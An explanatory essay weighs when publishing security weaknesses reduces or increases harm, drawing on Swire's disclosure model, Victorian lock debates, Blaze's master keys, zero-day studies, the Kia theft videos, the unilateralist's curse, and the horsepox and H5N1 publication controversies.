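Publishing the software flaw reduces harm unless it more than quadruples the harm to people without the update. Publishing the lock's weakness is worse than silence if it raises harm to the remaining owners by more than about 5%. Where no defence exists, any rise makes publication harmful. The formula assumes the fix arrives at once, but if it takes a month, everyone is exposed in the meantime.

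### When secrecy works

Computer security experts often say there is "no security through obscurity", because a system whose details are public gets more scrutiny and better repairs. But a wartime slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message announcing a paper on the subject, the American law professor Peter Swire concluded that both clichés are often wrong.

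Swire's model sorts disclosures by how much they help each side. The synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* names the four resulting cases:

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Swire attributes much of the difference between computers and armies to what he calls the *first-time attack*. Suppose a fort has ten gates, one of them unguarded. An attacker who gets a single attempt and doesn't know which gate is unguarded has a 10% chance of choosing it. Publishing its location raises this to 100%, so secrecy helps the defender a great deal. An attacker who can test the gates safely will find the open one after five or six tests on average, so secrecy causes only a short delay.

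Hackers can usually probe a firewall thousands of times, or buy a copy of a popular program and study it at home. CITP's *Security by Obscurity* restates Swire's point that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. An army gains by hiding the location of its land mines because a soldier who steps on one may not be able to tell anyone, and because outsiders can do little to help the army place them better.

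The case for open source assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, leads to better designs, and spreads good defences to other people. Any of these assumptions can fail. Publishing a password, for instance, helps attackers, and defenders learn nothing from it. Disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users who can't be informed without also informing attackers, and who can't be ordered to install a repair. An army gains less from disclosure because its users belong to one organisation, which can inform them privately and order them to install the repair.

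Some security practitioners disliked the paper. On the mailing list Full Disclosure, Dave Aitel called it "academic fluff" and said Swire had never written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Swire agreed that he had not, and asked what was wrong with the argument about repeated attacks. A more useful criticism is that the model cannot show which side gains more when a disclosure helps both a lot, which is when people most need an answer. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an otherwise admiring post, points out the underlying limitation that the model has only rankings of high and low, without numbers.

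### Three kinds of government secret

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) ask when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They distinguish three kinds of such information.

*Organisational information* describes how terrorists operate. American forces captured more than a million documents in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere, and researchers used the declassified ones to identify weaknesses common to secret organisations. Terrorists could in principle read the same documents and correct their mistakes. Shapiro and Siegel think society can usually make better use of such material than terrorists can, and they would release it whenever that is so.

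Deciding whether to publish a list of foiled plots would be harder. Each terrorist group sees only its own failures, so it would learn a lot from the list. But without one, researchers cannot tell whether a year had few attacks because of good policing or because terrorists made few attempts.

*General information* can lead either side to weaknesses that neither had noticed. Shapiro and Siegel model this as a race. In each period, the government looks for weaknesses to repair and the terrorists look for weaknesses to exploit. Waiting may bring the terrorists a better target, but it costs them money and gives the government time to repair more. Eventually they stop looking and attack the best target they have found. Releasing information speeds up both searches, so which side gains more depends on how well each uses it.

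A simplified version shows why. If the government finds weaknesses at rate *g* and terrorists at rate *t*, the chance that terrorists find a particular weakness first is *t* / (*t* + *g*). With *g* = 5 and *t* = 1, that chance is 1/6, or about 17%. A release that doubles both rates leaves it unchanged. A release that triples the government's rate and doubles the terrorists' lowers it to 2/17, or about 12%. One that doubles the government's rate and triples the terrorists' raises it to 3/13, or about 23%.

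Defenders gained more than attackers from public information about fingerprint checks at American borders. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja analysed performance figures from a government agency's website and found that known terrorists could get past the system. They also found a change that would improve it even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked, and the programme began to adopt a version of that change. The programme's managers had never considered the problem, so they would not have known which expert to consult in private.

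*Target-specific information* concerns a weakness that the government already knows about. Releasing it makes terrorists more likely to know of the target, but may also lead someone to protect it. Suppose an attack on a chemical plant would succeed half the time, and publicity would force improvements that cut this to 30%. If there is an 80% chance that terrorists already know of the weakness, the chance that they could carry out a successful attack falls from 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% to 30%, even if the publicity tells every terrorist about it. If there is only a 10% chance that they already know, the chance that they could succeed rises from 5% to 30%. With these numbers, release helps if the chance that they already know is above 60%.

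Publicity can improve protection where private warnings may not, because a company does not pay for all the harm an attack would cause. The owner of a chemical plant expects to pay for repairs but not for the neighbours' years of medical care, and so spends too little on security. American power companies had long kept few spare transformers for isolated substations, although replacements could take months. They began to take the problem seriously only after many articles had described it.

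Shapiro and Siegel favour release when terrorists probably know already, when the improvement in defence would be large, and when officials would face little political backlash if an attack followed. Anyone can see tank cars of dangerous chemicals passing through a city, so terrorists would learn little from a report about them. Terrorists would need to do substantial research to find out that airport swabs miss a certain class of explosive, so the authorities should keep that secret. Protecting one target can also lead an attacker to choose another, so officials have to consider all the targets together.

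Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 people who worked in American homeland security to find out how officials make these decisions. Two thirds said that secrecy had increased since 2000, and 60% said that changes in the control of information had made society no safer or less safe. Large majorities also thought that defenders had more resources and that terrorists knew more about targets, both of which favour openness in the model. Fear of blame may explain why secrecy increased anyway, since 53% thought a backlash "very likely" if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. The respondents were former students of one security programme giving their opinions, so the survey is better evidence of how officials think than of how secrecy affected safety.

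Estimates of what defenders gain depend heavily on the assumption that society has far more analytical talent than its enemies. In 2010, that was a reasonable assumption about small underground groups. But having many experts helps only if some of them choose to work on the problem. AI models also now do some of the analysis for attackers who have no staff, like the lone hacker whom Anthropic caught breaking into political organisations.

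### Hobbs and the locks of 1851

People were arguing about this long before computers. In 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked a lock made by Chubb, one of the most respected English firms. He then tried a padlock that another firm, Bramah, had kept in its window for many years, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. Bramah protested that nobody had watched him do it, but paid the reward.

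Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) replied to people who thought it wrong to discuss the weaknesses of locks openly. In a passage that computer security experts still quote, it argued that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more about picking locks than an author could teach them, so honest people should know as much. The passage is usually attributed to Hobbs, but according to the preface, George Dodd compiled the material, Charles Tomlinson revised it, and Hobbs corrected the proofs.

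The book compares locks to milk. An exposé of how traders adulterated London's milk taught customers to be careful. Nervous readers had feared that it would teach the trick, but the milkmen already knew it. The book also argues that discussion would stimulate invention, and there is some evidence that it did. The Bramah firm examined its defeated padlock, found it inferior in three respects to its newer ones, and put an improved version in the window. Chubb produced three new designs, although Hobbs and Dodd doubted that they were much of an advance. Hobbs sold locks himself, so he had a commercial interest in both the argument and the verdict on his rivals.

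George Price, another Victorian writer on locks, was less impressed. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, he complained that Hobbs had taught the method to every lock-picker in England with the necessary tools and skill. He also pointed out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier and that "very few people did know". If he was right, the method became common knowledge only through the publicity of 1851, and criminals may have known less about it beforehand than Hobbs and Dodd supposed.

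### Blaze's master keys

The computer scientist Matt Blaze restarted the argument in 2003 with his paper on deriving a building's master key from an ordinary one. He had spent some months quietly telling locksmiths, the police and security experts about the method. Blaze explained in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that he went public when there were signs that the details were circulating among criminals, because he no longer thought secrecy was possible.

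Angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze that everyone already knew about the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. These complaints are compatible if "everyone" means locksmiths, though Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, dismissed them as cancelling each other out. Darlington (2003), who had once worked in the trade, wrote that the techniques were over 100 years old and familiar to any locksmith who had taken the trade association's course on master keys. People outside the trade who might misuse the techniques, such as a tenant with a grudge, had probably not taken that course.

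Blaze's stronger argument was that secrecy had harmed customers. He had heard that the industry had known of the weakness for over half a century without warning them. Locks that resisted the method were available but sold poorly because buyers did not know they had a reason to pay for them. Secrecy had therefore left existing buildings exposed and led people to fit the weaker locks in new ones.

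In this case, the answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are mixed. Lock owners had not known about the weakness, so the warning was valuable to them, and trade journalists passed it on. In *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, Windle told building managers that it might be time to review their security. But Blaze said that no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Managers could limit the damage by using separate systems for different floors or departments, but someone had to do the work in every building. Makers of electronic hotel locks have since had the same problem. Publication probably helped dishonest keyholders more than it helped owners in the short run, but the balance could reverse over decades as buyers replaced old locks with better ones.

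Burglary figures could not easily settle the question. Blaze noted that making a false master key leaves no evidence, so a burglary committed with one may look like the work of someone with a genuine key.

### Knowledge with no patch

Nuclear weapon designs are the clearest case of knowledge that favours attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine that scientists in the 1960s had published research on enriching uranium. The research would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not protect their own, because centrifuge designs are no help in building shelters. Civil defence planners need to know roughly how large an explosion would be and how fallout spreads, but they can learn this without knowing how to make a bomb.

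Nuclear weapons can deter an attack even though they cannot stop one, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote. A country that learns to build them may be safer from a neighbour that already has them. This is a kind of defensive benefit, but it depends on leaders staying rational and avoiding accidents, and it does not grow if the knowledge also reaches a group with no territory to threaten.

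Research on a virus helps defenders more if they can turn it into a treatment within a reasonable time, and that varies by disease. There is still no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, so a publication about a similarly difficult virus might help attackers long before it helped doctors. Drone attacks on airports and oil facilities are difficult to defend against for a different reason. A drone can approach from many directions and strike many points, and nobody has a cheap way to block them all.

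AI research often exposes weaknesses in social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone and obtain money. They exploited trust in a familiar voice, a useful and deeply ingrained habit that people can't change quickly. A program might detect the fake, but a company using it might have to monitor ordinary calls and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can also adapt. The team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

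From such examples, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They support this with arguments rather than measurements, and the share will depend on the kind of research. Their warning about borrowing language from software security is easier to accept. Letting users "make decisions for themselves" sounds generous when they have a patch to install, but without one they are left with a problem they cannot solve.

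### Attacks before and after disclosure

Software has the best data. A *zero-day attack* exploits a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so there is no patch and antivirus programs usually fail to recognise the attack. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for such attacks in records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They checked whether malicious files known to exploit particular flaws had appeared on any of the computers before those flaws became public.

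"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Most of the attacks affected few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks using each flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

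A rise of up to 100,000 times in the number of attacks does not by itself count against disclosure, even though publishing a software flaw stopped being worthwhile in the invented example above once the harm to unprotected people more than quadrupled. The researchers counted attacks that Symantec's software recognised, and these do much less harm than attacks it misses. Before disclosure, the attackers were mostly choosing particular victims. Suppose they made 20 break-ins that cost the victims $1 million each. After disclosure, criminals make 200,000 attempts, of which 200 succeed, costing $5,000 each. The number of attacks has risen 10,000-fold, while the harm has fallen from $20 million to $1 million.

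The 18 flaws are also unrepresentative because attackers already knew about all of them, so disclosure ended a secret advantage. When only a friendly researcher has found a flaw, attackers have no such advantage to lose, and publication could lead to many attacks where there were none. These data cannot show how often that happens.

There is good evidence that attackers pay attention to disclosures. Of all the flaws that attackers used against individual computers, 42% appeared in attacks within 30 days after disclosure. It is harder to tell whether the attackers learned from the announcement or from the patch, which vendors often release at the same time or soon after. A skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed, so a vendor that released a patch without an announcement would still give much of the secret away.

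Patches take time to reach people too. Bilge and Dumitras cite research showing that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update systems and that more than 10% of security patches had bugs of their own, which gives cautious administrators a reason to wait. Automatic updates have since made managing updates easier for many home users.

Attackers have become faster. The security company VulnCheck reported that in the first half of 2025, about 32% of the flaws known to have been exploited were attacked on or before the day of their official publication, up from about 24% in 2024. These percentages exclude most flaws, which never appear in any known attack. They also combine attacks that began before publication, which publication cannot have caused, with attacks that followed within hours. Still, they show that a defender who waits a month to install an urgent patch is sometimes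 exposed to attacks for that whole month.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A secret flaw is fairly safe as long as its finder is trustworthy and others are unlikely to rediscover it. When rediscovery is common, keeping the flaw secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it.

Two studies from 2017 gave different estimates of how often more than one party finds the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had kept them secret. They estimated that in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as web browsers and Android, and concluded that between 15% and 20% had at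 least two independent discoverers within a year.

If these rates stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw within five years would be about 25% using the RAND figure and between 56% and 67% using the other. The estimates probably differ because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. A group that sells or uses exploits prefers flaws that are hard to find, whereas the second study drew on programs that many researchers were searching at once, often for rewards. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both estimates may be too low. Both also predate AI models that can search code for flaws. People who run similar models on the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws.

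### The race to patch PHP

In October 2026, researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, after auditing it with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency patches on October 21, according to The Next Web. Defenders normally get a head start because they learn of a flaw before attackers do. This time word leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Many people feared that attackers with AI tools would exploit the flaws before the administrators of millions of websites could patch them, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites.

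In the formula, an early leak raises *m* while *s* is still close to zero. Even a good patch then doesn't help most users for the first few hours or days, and temporarily blocking the route of attack may be the only defence available. SC Media UK reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

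The decoys show that the flaws were usable and that attackers were trying them. The absence of a mass attack in five days is harder to interpret. Administrators may have patched quickly, the restrictions may have worked, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on real websites. Some victims may also not have noticed the attacks.

A month later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's November 2026 account of the findings, attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. They used known methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that fixes exist but people often don't install them. For someone deciding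 when to publish, the main consequence is that a delay between the announcement and the repair is now riskier.

### A car-theft method on social media

Thieves, not researchers, spread the method for stealing certain Kia and Hyundai cars. These models lacked an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. In the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on only about a quarter of the two companies' American models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. Local thieves had known of the weakness for some time. From 2022, teenagers across the United States learned of it from videos on TikTok and other platforms, and many of them stole cars for fun.

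According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurers' records, the rate of theft claims for the two brands was more than ten times as high in the first half of 2023 as in the first half of 2020. The method required almost no skill, so the videos enabled thefts by people who would never have discovered it themselves and had perhaps never thought of stealing a car.

Car theft increased across the country during the pandemic, so some of these cars would have been stolen even without the videos. Theft claims for other makes give an estimate of how many. If claims for Kia and Hyundai rose 11-fold while claims for similar cars from other companies rose by half, the general trend would explain a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of 11 ÷ 1.5, or about 7.3, for whatever was peculiar to the two brands. Publicity is by far the best explanation for the rest of the increase, because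 thefts rose so sharply for cars with this weakness, and soon after the videos spread. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the videos from that of news reports about them, or of thieves teaching their friends.

No similar comparison was possible for the 18 software flaws, because there was no matching group of flaws that attackers were exploiting but nobody had disclosed. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers need either such a group or flaws that became public at different times for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were.

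In 2023 the two companies began offering a free software update that prevents this kind of theft. The Highway Loss Data Institute reported in 2024 that theft claims were 53% lower for updated cars than for comparable cars without the update, and that claims for theft of the whole vehicle were 64% lower. Owners chose whether to get the update, which may have biased the comparison. Careful owners may have been more likely both to get it and to park in safer places, which would exaggerate the benefit, but owners in neighbourhoods with many thefts also had more reason to get it, which would hide some of the benefit.

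If the update prevents 64% of thefts, and every car at risk had it, the formula's break-even point would be 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. The rise attributed to publicity was probably well above that, and many owners never got the update. So the videos almost certainly caused more harm than the resulting update has prevented, at least in the first years. The publicity also pushed the manufacturers to fix a weakness they had left in their cars for years, much as Blaze hoped to push the lock industry. A private warning backed by a regulator might have achieved this with far less harm.

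However, vandalism claims were about 60% higher for the updated cars, presumably because thieves broke in, tried the method and only then found that it no longer worked. The companies had supplied window stickers to announce the update, but these could deter only thieves who noticed and believed them.

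## Deciding who should decide on disclosure

Any thief who knew how to steal a Kia could post a video about it, and the others could not stop them. Well-meaning people can be in the same position. If ten scientists know of a dangerous discovery and nine think it too risky to publish, the tenth can still publish it.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduced the term *unilateralist's curse* for the tendency of a group to act more often than it should when any one member can act alone, even if every member cares only about the common good. In one of the paper's invented examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

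Suppose that releasing some information would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* people has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding the opposite. The information stays secret only if all *n* people judge correctly, so:

probability of release = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release the information (*p* = 5%), the probability of release is 5% with one person, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. The probability rises even though nobody in this example is selfish or especially careless, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

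Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues also give a more detailed model, in which each person estimates the value of a release with some random error. If the true value is −1 and a typical error is 1, one person acting alone has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the true value is −2, the chance for five people falls to 11%. The curse is therefore most likely when a release is only mildly harmful, because a small error is then enough to make it look good. A disastrous release is less likely to happen this way, but it does far more harm.

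The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If twenty scientists have all relied on the same faulty risk assessment, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of release will be closer to 5% than to 64%. If they work in four laboratories and everyone in a laboratory shares one opinion, they make only four independent judgements, and the chance is about 19%. Hardly anyone knows *p* or how many people could act, so the model is more useful for showing which way a group is likely to err than for predicting how often.

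### Remedies, and the power to block

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole acts about as often as it would without the unilateralist's curse.

People who disagree about whether to disclose a hazard can start by comparing their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. But explaining the hazard to other people spreads it, and someone who knows about it may not know who else does.

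A person who cannot consult anyone can correct their own estimate of a release's value. They should ask what they would believe if everyone else had considered the release and decided against it, because their own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation for a real decision.

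Under the third remedy, people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group or to one of its members. Even choosing that member arbitrarily, by height for example, would remove the group's bias, though not the member's own mistakes. A majority vote does better. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to imagine how it would go.

The table compares these rules for five people who each have a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful release and a 5% chance of misjudging a useful one.

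| Rule | Chance of releasing something harmful | Chance of withholding something useful |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can release | 23% | Almost zero |
| Any one person can block | Almost zero | 23% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 5% | 5% |
| The majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The second row shows the opposite of the curse. When any one person can block a release, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A system that requires approval from a university, a funder, a ministry and a journal has the same weakness, because each approval is another chance for a mistaken refusal.

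The majority's error rate is very low only if the five people's errors are independent. If all five share a mistaken belief, the vote is no better than one person's judgement.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who never learned to do the work because they thought it was dangerous. It also leaves out the public, who may bear most of the harm.

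Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, is a hard case for the principle. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that outsiders might have voted for the leak. They also suggest that deference to authority may once have been so strong that the curse did some good by offsetting it.

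*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, sides with the mavericks and fairly warns that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. But Ellsberg's leak differs from publishing a dangerous method. The officials who could have leaked the papers worked for the government that the papers embarrassed, so they were biased judges of the public good. The public also had an obvious use for the truth about a war, whereas few people need instructions for making a virus. And a group that wrongly withholds a method can correct the mistake by publishing later, but publication can't be undone.

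### The horsepox paper

In 2016 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The journal PLOS ONE published the paper in January 2018.

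*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argued that the horsepox paper made it easier to create smallpox. Only two laboratories are allowed to keep the smallpox virus, and anyone who could make it would bypass that restriction. Inglesby saw little benefit to offset this risk, because nobody had shown any sign of funding the years of work that a new vaccine would need. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) also found that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and that the business case was even weaker.

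The researchers also wanted to show that such a virus could be made. Inglesby objected that the same reasoning would justify creating any new pandemic risk in order to prove that it exists.

In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) replied that talented scientists could already work from the published literature and did not need a blueprint. They added that the work still required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Better tools for building viruses might also lead to new vaccines and cancer treatments.

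Their first two points cover experts who do not need the paper and amateurs who cannot use it. They leave out the people in between, who could follow the paper but could not have written it. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do, so this group seems to include some very capable people. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, took a milder view than Inglesby. They expected such work to remain difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker.

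*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) presents the case as an example of the unilateralist's curse and quotes an illustration by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis. In it, 100 well-meaning scientists each decide independently whether to make horsepox. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to make it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

The real case only partly fits the model. Probably far fewer than 100 laboratories had the skill, the money and the wish to do the work. Evans also had a commercial partner, whereas the people in the model care only about the common good.

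Evans did not act in complete isolation either. He sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, and in 2015 he declared to another WHO group that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in making a pox virus. He and Noyce obtained their university's approval and a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. But the smallpox committee did not learn of the experiment until Evans presented the finished work at a meeting in November 2016. Endy, who was at the meeting, called the experiment "a unilateral act". By Evans's own account, the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the work.

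NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) contains the best evidence that wider consultation would have helped. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of horsepox. Evans had asked about it in 2014 but did not pursue it, because he worried that a forgotten restriction might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, said he had not known the sample was available and would not have wanted to make the virus if he had known. A conversation that included Lederman and the agency might have made the experiment unnecessary without a vote.

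Two journals rejected the paper before PLOS ONE accepted it, and at least one mentioned biosecurity. PLOS ONE sent the paper to its committee on dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. The committee's chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus expert who knew Evans well. He told NPR that the paper built on methods already in the open literature. The members discussed it by email for a couple of weeks and consulted no outside security experts. Several people wrote to the journal before publication to object, and one letter included a request to hold back some details to allow time for a broader discussion.

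Inglesby points out that a paper refused by other journals can still be published if just one accepts it. If each journal independently had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous paper, a team would have a 49% chance of publishing it after trying three journals and an 89% chance after trying ten. The unilateralist's curse fits journals better than horsepox laboratories because there are many journals and authors can try them one after another.

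Lentzos would reverse the burden of proof, so that researchers, funders and publishers had to show that the work was not dangerous. The rule is attractive for research on close relatives of smallpox. But if it applied to all of biology, anyone with a plausible worry could veto a project, since hardly any research can be proved harmless.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and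 Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

In the wild, H5N1 seldom infected people but often killed those it infected. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, of which 340 were fatal. Some scientists thought these figures made the virus look deadlier than it was, because people with mild infections never went to hospital and so weren't counted.

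American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused, to review both papers. The board could not order changes or prevent publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it unanimously advised the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. Selected scientists would still receive the full versions. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was concerned mainly about deliberate misuse and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories.

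Supporters of full publication argued that it would help officials watch for a natural pandemic. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though no single strain had all of them. Someone who knew which mutations mattered could look for them in samples from birds and give early warning. *Dual-use decision making* adds that supporters also hoped the work would raise awareness of the threat and help develop treatments.

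Opponents thought the researchers were creating a danger rather than studying an existing one. Lewis and colleagues report that these opponents worried the published sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a damaging strain.

The sequences' value for surveillance depends on whether health officials have samples from the right birds, a laboratory that can analyse them quickly and the means to act if they find a worrying mutation. An attacker who could use the sequences would not have to wait for any of this. But a pandemic could also begin naturally, so even a modest improvement in surveillance might be worth a lot.

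Forty flu researchers began a moratorium on such experiments, which lasted about a year. Meanwhile, Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers. On March 30, 2012, the board reversed its advice, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further review. It now judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowledge of the mutations could improve surveillance. The government had also launched a new policy on dual-use research the day before the vote, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

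The US government approved publication in April, as HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012) reported, and both papers appeared within about two months. The Dutch government also tried to control the release of Fouchier's work through its export rules.

The board's two decisions show why a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than it looks. If the members had judged independently, they would have been very unlikely to all make the same mistake in December. But they had all read the same manuscripts, so an unclear passage or a missing fact could mislead everyone at once. New information that changed one member's mind could then change many others' minds too.

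The board's review also came late, after Fouchier had announced his result and journalists around the world had reported it. An earlier panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety, but deliberate misuse "didn't really surface", one of its members recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to publish shows attackers which work experts consider dangerous. It can also reward scientists who want notoriety or citations.

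### Deciding before the work begins

American rules have moved towards earlier review, mostly by attaching conditions to government money. The 2012 policy covered certain experiments with listed dangerous organisms. Horsepox was not on the list and a private company paid for the work, and either fact alone would have put it outside the policy. A 2017 framework required special review before the health department funded work likely to create a virus that could cause a pandemic. Inglesby found it unclear whether even this framework would have slowed the horsepox experiment.

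In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy to replace both sets of rules a year later. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. The order called for a plan to cover privately funded research, whose exclusion from the rules was one of the gaps in the horsepox case.

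Scientists concerned about mirror life acted earlier still. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought nobody would be able to make such bacteria for at least a decade. They wanted scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the group had previously hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

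The warning created a small hazard by spreading a dangerous idea to people who had not thought of it. But an attacker could do almost nothing with the idea in 2024, while funders and governments could start acting on it immediately. The people who would have to give something up had also not yet built careers or companies around mirror bacteria. Evans's critics, by contrast, were asking a team to abandon a finished paper, and the WHO committee had no decision left to make about the experiment.

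An early warning has drawbacks too. It may stop useful research because of a danger that later turns out to be small, and it rests on predictions that nobody can safely test by making the organism. The mirror-life warning limited the harm to research by leaving room for work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

### "Someone else will publish anyway"

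Scientists often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Noyce and Evans go too far when they extend this to the claim that all attempts to oppose technological advances have failed over the centuries, because temporary restraint has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

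Even if publication is inevitable, its timing may matter. If there is a 50% chance each year that another group will publish, a team that stays silent delays the release by about two years on average. Defenders could use that time to develop a treatment or repair a system. The delay achieves little if nobody uses it, perhaps because defenders do not know that they need to.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should choose the rule they want the whole field to follow. They give the same answer to researchers who say that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Many small additions can together help an attacker a lot. And if every group publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation is self-fulfilling.

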